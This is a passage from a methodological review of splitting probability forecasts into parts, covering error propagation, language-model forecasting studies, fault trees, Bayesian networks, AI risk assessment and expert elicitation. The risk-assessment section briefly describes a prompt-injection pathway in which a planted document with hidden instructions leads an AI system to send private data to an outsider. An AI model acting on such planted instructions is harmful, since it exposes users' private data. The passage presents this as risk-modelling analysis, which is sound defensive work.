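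The choice of formula may explain some of the disagreement. The law of total probability takes a weighted average, so if a business student says 0.95 in one case and 0.60 in the other, and the cases are equally likely, the answer is 0.775. Averaging moderates overconfidence and cancels some random error. The chain rule multiplies probabilities, which has no such moderating effect. The business students' results are therefore better evidence for splitting a forecast into alternative scenarios than for splitting it into a chain of steps. The tasks also differed, since the students were answering general-knowledge questions and Wright and colleagues' participants were forecasting.

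### How errors in the parts add up

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* compares the random error of a computed probability with that of a direct estimate. A simple case shows how errors in the components carry through. Suppose an expert judges the probability of C to be a if X happens and b if it doesn't, and gives X a probability of w. Each of the three judgements has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The variance of the computed probability, which is its standard deviation squared, is then approximately

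w²s² + (1 − w)²s² + (a − b)²s².

The last term comes from the error in w, and the others come from the errors in a and b.

If X has a probability of 0.5, s is 0.10, and a and b differ by 0.5, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.0075, so its standard deviation is 0.087. That is 13% lower than for a direct estimate with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a and b differ by 0.9 instead, the combined estimate's standard deviation is 0.114, which is 14% higher than the direct estimate's. The two standard deviations are equal when a and b differ by about 0.71.

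If X has no bearing on C, the standard deviation falls to 0.071, because the expert has in effect estimated the same probability twice and averaged the results. Random error falls most when the condition is irrelevant. A relevant condition can still be worth using if it makes a and b easier to estimate, but the improvement may be small. With a difference of 0.9, halving the errors in a and b to 0.05 lowers the standard deviation only to 0.097. Nearly all the remaining error comes from w, so an analyst who splits a forecast on a decisive event needs a good estimate of that event's probability.

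These figures also assume independent errors. An expert who is too optimistic about C if X happens may also be too optimistic about C if X doesn't happen. When a and b differ by 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in a and b raises the standard deviation back to 0.10, which cancels the whole benefit.

Averaging over more conditions does not always reduce the error. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) points out that earlier analyses held the precision of each judgement constant as conditions were added, which is unrealistic and sometimes impossible. For example, twenty equally likely conditions have a probability of 0.05 each, so an error of 0.10 could make one of the estimates negative. When precision varies with the number of conditions, splitting may always help, never help, or help only near some best number of conditions.

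Multiplication makes shared errors worse. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is too high by a factor of

1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44,

or 44%. With five such components the factor is 2.49. If all five are 20% too low, the product is only a third of what it should be.

Independent errors partly cancel, as they do with likelihood ratios. For the product of four components to beat a direct estimate, each component's error on a logarithmic scale must be less than half the direct estimate's error if the component errors are independent, and less than a quarter if they are identical. The immigration problem fell far short of this standard because people's guesses about each part varied as much as their guesses about the total. Multiplying those guesses produced a much wider range.

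### Few tests on real forecasts

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that almost none of the research on decomposition concerns multiplying the probabilities of several steps, the method forecasters actually use. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years. Only a few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group.

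The clearest successes in that review involve time series, such as monthly sales. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes one of them, a 1990 program called GRAFFECT, which had users identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before making a forecast. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided ones and about as good as those from statistical methods. But someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented event has no such series to decompose.

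The criticism is largely justified. Of the experiments with people described above, only the one by Wright and colleagues tested computed probabilities for combinations of real future events, and it had 36 participants. That is also too little evidence to show that multiplying probabilities harms forecasts. The post's author changed its title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against decomposition was as weak as the evidence for it.

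The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. Each forecaster would need less than six hours. But 70 forecasts are probably too few. In the most relevant test with language models, the difference in Brier score was about 0.01, and 500 questions were barely enough to detect it.

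### Language models with and without sub-questions

Researchers can have a language model answer hundreds of questions both directly and by splitting them into sub-questions. The results so far depend on how the model uses its answers to the sub-questions.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions, using four models from 2024. Asking the models to break the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and asking them to make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from simple quantities, worsened it by 0.008. Neither change was statistically significant. Asking them to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, which was significant, and produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt.

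In a second study, the researchers tested a prompt written by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Under this prompt, the model estimated the odds of the event, listed two or three related statements, estimated the odds of the event if each one were true, and then gave an overall judgement. This worsened the score by 0.023. The prompt did not request the probabilities of the related statements, so no formula could have combined the answers. The experiment shows that asking a model for components can make its forecasts worse if the model still has to combine them itself.

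*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result, also without using a formula to combine the answers. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and answered them. Gemini 3 Pro then read the sub-questions and answers along with the original research and made the final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the sub-questions. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better 94.4% of the time.

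The sub-questions also brought in extra research, mostly done two days later, which could explain the difference. But the improvement was entirely in calibration. The part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Fresh news should normally improve that ability, so the sub-questions may have worked partly by making the forecasts less extreme, as conditioning did for the business students.

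*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* tests a system that does use a formula. An AI agent calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, such as a distribution of future share prices. It then judges a likelihood ratio for each factor the model leaves out, and the system multiplies these together, much as PIP did. On 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, the system beat agents that searched the web and wrote a forecast in prose. It also searched differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

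A smaller test on 37 events comes closer. The full system had a Brier score of 0.0764. When the agent combined the same kinds of evidence in prose, the score was 0.0815, slightly worse than the 0.0802 for the starting probability alone. In this test, the additional evidence helped only when a formula combined it. Removing the check for overlapping factors worsened the score to 0.0824. These differences are small for 37 events, and many of the system's questions were about share prices, for which good quantitative models exist.

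The agent's errors also differed from those of Edwards's participants. When another language model reviewed a set of share-price forecasts after the outcomes were known, it judged that the agent had exaggerated the effect of a factor much more often than it had understated it.

None of these experiments shows whether making more direct estimates with the same effort would have worked better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast each event along with related ones, such as its opposite and a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. Adjusting the forecasts as little as possible to make them coherent improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking the original question ten times and averaging the answers improved it by 6.6%.

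A small language model trained to reconcile the forecasts did better still, improving the score by 9.3%. Most of that gain came from reading the reasoning behind each forecast. Without it, the improvement was only 2.7%. An untrained model also made the forecasts coherent, but it worsened their score by 4%.

The experiments with people have the same gap. Splitting a problem took so much longer that MacGregor and Armstrong gave the people who did it only half as many problems. If the people estimating directly had spent as long on each problem, the advantage of splitting might have been smaller.

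Models may also be poor at choosing what to split on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions would divide their own forecasts. The researchers then generated many forecasts of each event and recorded where they disagreed. The predicted questions overlapped with the observed ones less than they would have if the researchers had pooled all the questions and divided them at random. For one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The mismatch may be partly because the predicted questions were broader. Even so, a model's first list of sub-questions is a doubtful basis for splitting a question.

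### When to split

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a procedure for deciding whether to split a question about a quantity. The analyst first asks people how much they know about the answer. If they know little, about 20 people estimate it directly, and splitting is worth considering if the highest quarter of their estimates average at least one million. The analyst then compares how much people's estimates vary for the whole, for the parts, and for the answer recomputed from the parts, and keeps the direct estimate if it varies least.

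Following that last step would have meant rejecting their most successful split, which was about car accidents. The direct guesses agreed more closely than the split estimates, with an upper quartile 15 times the lower one compared with 52 times, but the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 93.

No one has tested a comparable procedure for probabilities. The experiments and the error calculations suggest some working rules:

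- Split off any component that someone can look up or estimate from past cases.
- Split a forecast into scenarios if the probabilities of the scenarios are well established, or if the answer does not differ too much between them.
- Multiply a chain of probabilities only if each one is much easier to judge than the whole. Slightly easier isn't enough.
- Use different experts or data for different components if one person's optimism could affect them all.
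- Keep the direct estimate if the expert has seen the outcomes of many similar cases and the components would be unfamiliar hypotheticals.
- If time is short, compare the cost of splitting with the cost of collecting more direct estimates.

These rules give little guidance on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because few of the components have a known value and no expert has a track record. Splitting the question may still show people where they disagree, which is useful even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

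## Choosing the components and how they connect

An analyst who decides to split a question still has to choose the parts and the rule that joins them. This choice can change the answer as much as the experts' numbers do. Most forecasts use one of five structures, or a mixture of them:

| Structure | What experts supply | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | The probability of each event, given that all the earlier ones have happened | The outcome requires every event in a sequence |
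| Alternative routes | The probability of each route, and how far the routes overlap | Any one of several routes is enough |
| Scenarios | The probability of each scenario, and of the outcome in each | One uncertain circumstance affects everything else |
| Product of quantities | A number or range for each factor | The answer is an amount, such as yearly losses |
| Bayesian network | A table of conditional probabilities for each variable | Several events share causes |

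A chain is the simplest structure, and Joseph Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI are a well-known example. But a chain describes only one route to the outcome, so if there are others, the estimate will be too low even if every component is accurate.

The probability that at least one of several routes occurs depends on how much they overlap. If three routes each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If no two can occur together, it is 0.3. If all three depend on the same failure and always occur together, it is 0.1.

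Safety engineers draw routes and chains as trees. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how the main kinds could apply to AI. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where the event needs all of them and OR where one is enough. An *event tree* works forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a company releases a model that is good at phishing, and the tree branches on whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. A *bow-tie* diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event, such as people losing control of an AI agent.

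Multiplying the averages of two quantities can also give the wrong answer when the quantities are dependent. Suppose a bad year for cyberattacks has 300 successful attacks costing $3 million each, a good year has 100 costing $1 million each, and bad and good years are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives $400 million a year. The true average is $500 million, which is higher because attacks cost more in the years when there are more of them.

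### A network with three variables

A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. Suppose a new AI model will cause harm only if a flaw gets through testing (F) and monitoring then misses the flaw's effects (M). Both are more likely if the company rushes the release (R). The analyst draws one arrow from R to F and another from R to M, and the experts supply five probabilities:

- P(R) = 0.3
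- P(F | R) = 0.5 and P(F | not R) = 0.1
- P(M | R) = 0.6 and P(M | not R) = 0.1

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. With no arrow between F and M, they are independent once it is known whether the company rushed. In a rushed release, both failures therefore have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and otherwise 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Overall,

P(F and M) = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.097.

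Taken separately, F has a probability of 0.22 and M has a probability of 0.25. Both numbers are accurate, but an analyst who asked only for them and multiplied them would get 0.055, little more than half the right answer.

A chain could also give 0.097, but the expert would have to supply P(M | F), which is 0.097 / 0.22 = 0.44. To estimate this unaided, the expert has to reason that a flaw suggests a rushed release, which in turn suggests weak monitoring. With the network, the computer does this reasoning. It can also reason from effect to cause. If investigators find a flaw, the probability that the company rushed rises from 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.22 = 0.68.

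The cost is the number of probabilities to elicit. The variables with arrows pointing into a variable are its *parents*, and experts must consider every combination of them. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs

2ᵏ

probabilities, which is 4 for two parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. With three possible values for every variable, even three parents require 54 numbers.

Analysts have two common ways to reduce this burden. One is to group the causes under intermediate variables. A variable with six parents needs 64 probabilities, but if the parents feed into two intermediate variables, three to each, the total falls to 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. This works only if each intermediate variable captures everything relevant about its three causes. The other is noisy-OR, a formula that assumes each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. Experts give one probability per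 cause, and two causes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 together produce the effect with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Noisy-OR fails if causes are harmless separately but dangerous together, as an AI system's knowledge of cyberattacks and its access to a sensitive network might be.

When an analyst knows that two risks tend to occur together but not why, Touzet and colleagues suggest using a *copula*, a function that describes dependence separately from the individual probabilities. If the analyst knows only that F has a probability of 0.22 and M has a probability of 0.25, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.22. Choosing a copula sets a value in that range, but the analyst still has to justify the choice.

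### Missing branches and divided ones

People find it hard to notice what a structure leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people trees of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a full tree, with branches for the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and so on, and a last branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that was missing three of the main branches. They should have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but their estimate for that branch was higher by only about half the required amount.

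*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a 1994 follow-up, tested three explanations for this error. It identified availability as the main one, meaning that causes seem less likely when they don't come to mind. Ambiguity about which causes belong in which category made the error worse. An "other" branch is a partial safeguard, because people will probably underestimate its likelihood.

Dividing a branch also changes its apparent importance. In *Fault Trees*, people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such effects with *support theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support in the person's mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

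s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the support. Naming the parts of A brings more possibilities to mind, so the parts together usually have more support than A does as a whole. When Tversky and Koehler asked about causes of death in the United States, people gave natural causes a probability of 58%. Their separate answers for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true figure is above 90%, so unpacking the category improved the answer here. It would have made things worse if people had started too high.

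Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found a related bias towards equal shares. They suggested that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts showed it too. Suppose an expert believes a catastrophe has a probability of 0.10, but the expert's answers put 70% of the weight on that belief and 30% on equal shares. If the categories are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the expert's answer for catastrophe is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. If the analyst divides catastrophe into four types and leaves "no catastrophe" whole, the answers for the four types add up to 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31.

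An analyst can unintentionally raise a forecast by listing many ways for an event to happen. Describing in equal detail how it could fail to happen should reduce the imbalance. The analyst could test how much the division affects the forecast by giving different experts lists that divide the possibilities differently.

### Finding informative conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried a systematic way of choosing conditions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then looked for earlier events that would substantially change this probability, usually at three successive dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or assuming an earlier event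 in the tree had happened. For each event, interviewees then gave a new probability of extinction assuming it occurred.

Staff turned the results into 75 precisely worded forecasting questions, adjusting thresholds so that no answer was nearly certain in advance. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, meaning how much learning the answer should change a person's forecast on average.

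One way to measure this uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives a formula that, for coherent probabilities, amounts to

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))],

where U is the final outcome, C is the condition, and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

In the earlier example, the expert gave a probability of 0.3 that computing spending would double, and a probability for the AI capability of 0.6 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't. The overall probability of the capability is therefore 0.25, which corresponds to 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether spending doubles would reduce this to 0.62 bits on average, removing 24% of the uncertainty. An event with a probability of only 0.01 that would raise the probability of the capability from 0.25 to 0.95 would change the forecast much more if it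 happened. But asking about it removes only 2% of the uncertainty on average, because it will almost certainly not happen.

Molly's formula allows incoherent answers, on the view that a change of mind is informative, so it can count an irrelevant condition as informative. For example, if someone first gives U a probability of 0.10, and then gives 0.13 whether or not C happens, the increase comes from thinking about U again and not from C.

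McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

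This comparison was easy to win because platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction by 2100. The ratings also came from eight people, who made some forecasts in a minute or less. Experts and superforecasters both valued questions about concrete harm from AI, but the experts seemed to put more weight on whether developers would succeed in aligning AI (making it pursue the goals they intend).

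Splitting a forecast on a decisive event helps in calculating today's probability only if the probability of that event is well known. Conditional trees are more useful for identifying which future events to watch and which would bring two people's forecasts closer together.

### Risk assessment adapted for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to trace how failures could lead to an accident and how likely each path is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, extend it to general-purpose AI systems, whose parts engineers cannot test separately as they would a pump or a valve. Assessors start from a catalogue of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world, and areas of possible impact. They then build pathways with six elements:

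1. A feature of the system, such as an ability to take in outside documents.
2. The hazard it creates, such as an attacker planting a document with hidden instructions.
3. Intermediate steps, such as the system adding that document to its store of knowledge.
4. The ways harm spreads or grows between steps, such as the system recalling the document during routine work.
5. The hazard at the point of impact, such as the system sending private data to an outsider.
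6. The part of society that suffers, here people's privacy and security.

Assessors work forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms, which makes it more likely that they will find a missing route. They estimate the likelihood of each step given the previous ones. In a simplified case,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Test results can help estimate the probability of a single step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it, but the assessor has to consider how closely the test resembled real conditions.

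The framework places likelihoods in nine bands instead of requiring exact figures. The top band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact numbers would suggest false precision for events with no precedent. Bands make the uncertainty visible, but it still grows when probabilities are multiplied. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, their product could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

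The framework summarizes each group of features by the highest risk level among its scenarios, so that milder scenarios cannot dilute a serious one. This also keeps longer lists of scenarios from producing higher totals, but it can understate risk. Ten mutually exclusive, equally severe scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, have a combined risk of 1 in 100, but the maximum is still 1 in 1,000. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest estimate as a deliberate precaution against underestimating risk. Its results are therefore not best guesses and would be hard to test for calibration.

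Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the listed examples may anchor assessors, and that estimates of events that have never happened are hard to validate. They had received reviews from risk experts and begun testing a spreadsheet with users, but they reported no evidence that the method makes estimates more accurate.

### Adversaries who adapt

Unlike a repaired pump, an attacker may respond to a fix by looking for another way in, so a model that treats attackers' choice of method as constant can exaggerate the benefit of a defense. Suppose attackers use phishing 80% of the time, with a 0.3 chance of success, and software flaws 20% of the time, with a 0.2 chance. Their overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28. A company then trains its staff, which cuts phishing's chance of success to 0.05. If the analyst changes only that number, the overall chance falls to 0.08. But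 attackers who notice the change will switch to software flaws, and their chance of success will be 0.20.

Repeated attempts raise a similar difficulty, because they may not be independent. If each attempt has a 1% chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 63%. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure, so this calculation can underestimate the risk. If the chance per attempt rises to 2% after the first 50, the chance of at least one success is 78%. Dependence can also make the calculation overestimate the risk. Suppose there is an even chance that one defence stops every attempt, and otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance. Each attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only 43%.

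One solution is to model the adversary's decision. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in Spain to forecast three decisions within the next 30 days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. Participants first estimated the probability of each decision directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act, and that person's actual chance of success. Finally, they estimated the probability directly again.

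If the chance of success is above the threshold, a perfectly rational person whose views the forecaster knew exactly would certainly act. The researchers compared this strict rule with three softer ones. The table shows the result of each rule in two invented cases. For the second rule, the forecaster's uncertainty about the gap between the chance of success and the threshold is assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.2.

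| Rule | Chance 0.7, threshold 0.6 | Chance 0.9, threshold 0.2 | Compared with direct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act whenever the chance is higher | 1.00 | 1.00 | Worse |
| Allow for the forecaster's uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.9998 | Better |
| Chance ÷ (chance + threshold) | 0.54 | 0.82 | Better |
| Logit rule, using exponentials of both numbers | 0.52 | 0.67 | Better |

The strict rule had worse Brier scores than the direct forecasts because it gave extreme answers, and all three softer rules had better scores. But the logit rule can only give probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so it may have done well mainly by preventing extreme forecasts. The recomposed forecasts generally helped the worst forecasters and hurt the best ones, which fits this explanation. Moving the direct forecasts towards 0.5 might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not report testing this.

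The recomposed forecasts were also not very good in absolute terms. About half had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. With only three events, the experiment is weak evidence for any particular rule, but it is stronger evidence that treating an adversary as perfectly predictable is dangerous.

Thinking about the components may also have improved participants' direct forecasts. About 30% of participants changed their direct forecasts after estimating the components, and the Brier scores of the changed forecasts improved by 0.05 on average.

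### When to stop, and what to do about doubt

An analyst can find where more detail would matter by changing one component at a time. In the network for the AI release, raising P(M | not R) from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the answer only from 0.097 to 0.104. Raising P(R) from 0.3 to 0.5 moves it to 0.155. If both changes are plausible, the analyst should next split P(R) according to why companies rush releases, and can leave P(M | not R) as it is.

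Splitting should stop when no plausible change to a component would affect the decision the forecast is meant to inform, or when an extra parent would require more judgements than the experts can make carefully. After writing 75 questions, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that most future projects explore fewer conditions and develop only one or two questions from each interview.

More detail does not resolve doubt about the structure itself. Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows in a Bayesian network are a strong assumption and hard to validate. The analyst can instead calculate the answer under several structures. If the network with a shared cause gets a weight of 0.6, and the version that treats the two failures as independent gets 0.4, the average is

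0.6 × 0.097 + 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.080.

The weights are additional judgements, so the two separate answers are worth reporting alongside the average. Averaging cannot account for a route that neither structure contains. Such routes need their own component, preferably estimated by people who have not seen the list of known routes and so are less likely to treat it as complete.

Experts may also disagree about the structure. Molly argues that people often divide a subject into different basic concepts, so two questions can seem redundant to one person and essential to another. Molly suggests having each person forecast with the other's tree instead of making everyone use the same one. If their answers then agree, they disagreed mainly about structure, but if the answers still differ, they also disagree about the numbers. An analyst who averages experts' component probabilities before checking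 this may be combining answers to different questions.

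## Eliciting and combining estimates from several experts

Experts can discover that they are answering different questions if they see one another's numbers and reasons before an analyst combines their estimates. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) makes this a standard step. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. Many Delphi panels try to reach a consensus, but IDEA keeps the experts' final estimates private and combines them with a formula. Murray and colleagues use IDEA in their models of AI risk.

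### An elicitation session

The analyst first has to word the questions. To learn how much AI helps criminals write malware, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest one a language model can solve. This means the model solves that task and easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate the probability that a cybercrime group with full access to the model would develop a particular type of malware. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the analyst can relate a model's test results to this probability.

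*Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) lists several common mistakes people make when they answer conditional questions. One is to swap the event and the condition. Most AI accidents might follow rushed releases, for example, even if few rushed releases lead to accidents. Another is to read "A and B" as "A and then B", and to estimate the probability of one event given the other instead of the probability of both.

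The wording should also make clear how the condition comes about. A doubling of spending on computing power is a stronger sign of technical progress if it happens because AI has become very profitable than if a government orders it. For estimates used in the chain rule and the law of total probability, experts should imagine simply learning that spending has doubled, and update their views on everything related to it.

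Each expert then investigates the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Experts give the bounds first so that they don't just add a little to either side of their best guess. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst rescales the ranges to make them comparable. Suppose an expert gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.5, a best guess of 0.3 and a confidence of 60%. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives bounds of 0.17 and 0.57.

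Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so nobody can check whether it was inside the range. The bounds are still useful for making experts consider evidence on both sides. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* applies IDEA to whether scientific claims would replicate, with participants giving the two bounds and a best estimate.

Next, a facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and asks the experts with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. After the discussion, each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, which the analyst then combines.

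Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on measurements that scientists would soon make at Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups gave first estimates, and 58 finished the second round. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute survey. During the discussion, one participant realised that an answer of 60 was a mistake and changed it to 0.6, which was closer to the true figure of 0.14.

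Participants typically revised only three of their 13 best estimates, and about two thirds of the revisions moved the estimate closer to the truth. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) also found that the protocol did well on geopolitical questions compared with a plain average and a prediction market.

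For most groups of five to nine people, the averaged estimate was more accurate than the typical individual's, but averaging all 58 people's estimates was no more accurate than the average group. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted their accuracy.

### Weighting experts by their performance

If credentials don't identify the best forecasters, an analyst can test the experts. Roger Cooke's Classical Model does this with *calibration questions*. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* defines these as questions closely related to the ones of interest, whose answers the analysts already know or will learn during the study. Experts usually answer with percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th.

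The first score, *statistical accuracy*, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose the true values for ten questions are evenly split above and below the expert's medians. If two values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, one on each side, the score is 0.83. If four fall outside, it is 0.10, and if six do, 0.002. The second score, *informativeness*, is higher for narrower ranges. As *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains, the analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Informativeness varies much less than statistical accuracy, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

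Statistical accuracy also penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, gives the example of an expert whose 90% ranges contain the expected nine out of ten true values, but who scores only 0.003 because all ten values are below the expert's medians. This penalty is useful in decomposition, where errors in the same direction compound.

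Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies of performance weighting since 2006, with 516 experts. In 33 of the earlier studies, 227 of 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Performance weights gave a better combined score than simpler averages in 26 of those 33 studies. They also outperformed equal weights on calibration questions not used to set the weights.

Part of performance weighting's advantage comes from its narrower ranges. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, equal weights tended to give higher statistical accuracy than performance weights, but much less informative results. Performance weighting can also leave very few experts with any influence. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two surgical residents out of nine participants received 93% of the weight based on their answers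 to 14 questions. The pooled estimates of patients' 30-day risk of death ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights, and from 12% to 51% with performance weights.

AI forecasters would need calibration questions about AI, since an early study found that experts' performance on general almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field. Suitable questions might include:

- the score a new model will get on a named test, before anyone publishes it
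- the number of ransomware attacks that a national agency will report next quarter
- the percentage of a company's staff who clicked on a link in an unpublished phishing exercise
- the number of days between a developer's next two major releases

Questions like these could support a model of next year's cybercrime. They would be much less informative about whether AI systems will seek power decades from now, because an expert can be well calibrated on test scores and have no insight into power-seeking. Weighting experts equally is easier to defend for such components.

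### Means, medians and odds

Even with equal weights, the analyst has to choose a type of average. The mean and the median are familiar. To pool odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, takes their geometric mean (for five experts, the fifth root of the product), and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.25:

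| Estimates | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.076 | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| The lowest falls to one in a million | 0.076 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| The highest rises to 0.9 | 0.206 | 0.02 | 0.044 |

For rare events, the mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. Pooled odds are more sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. The median limits the effect of both extremes, which helps if they are mistakes but not if the outlying expert knows something the others don't.

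The methods also differ in how they affect coherence. Means keep the probabilities of exclusive alternatives adding up to 1, but medians may not. If three experts each give 0.8 to a different one of three alternatives and 0.1 to the other two, every median is 0.1 and the medians add up to 0.3. Pooling odds has the advantage that, if all the experts agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, updating each expert's estimate before pooling gives the same answer as updating the pooled estimate.

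All three methods produce forecasts that are too cautious if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each independently finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both estimate a probability of 0.8, so any average is also 0.8. But their evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 16, which gives 0.94. If they relied on the same papers, 0.8 may be right.

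### Whether to pool or multiply first

In a decomposed forecast, the analyst can average the experts' answers to each component and then multiply, or multiply each expert's own components and then average the results. Suppose two experts estimate P(A) and P(B | A):

| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Multiply, then average | Average, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
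| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

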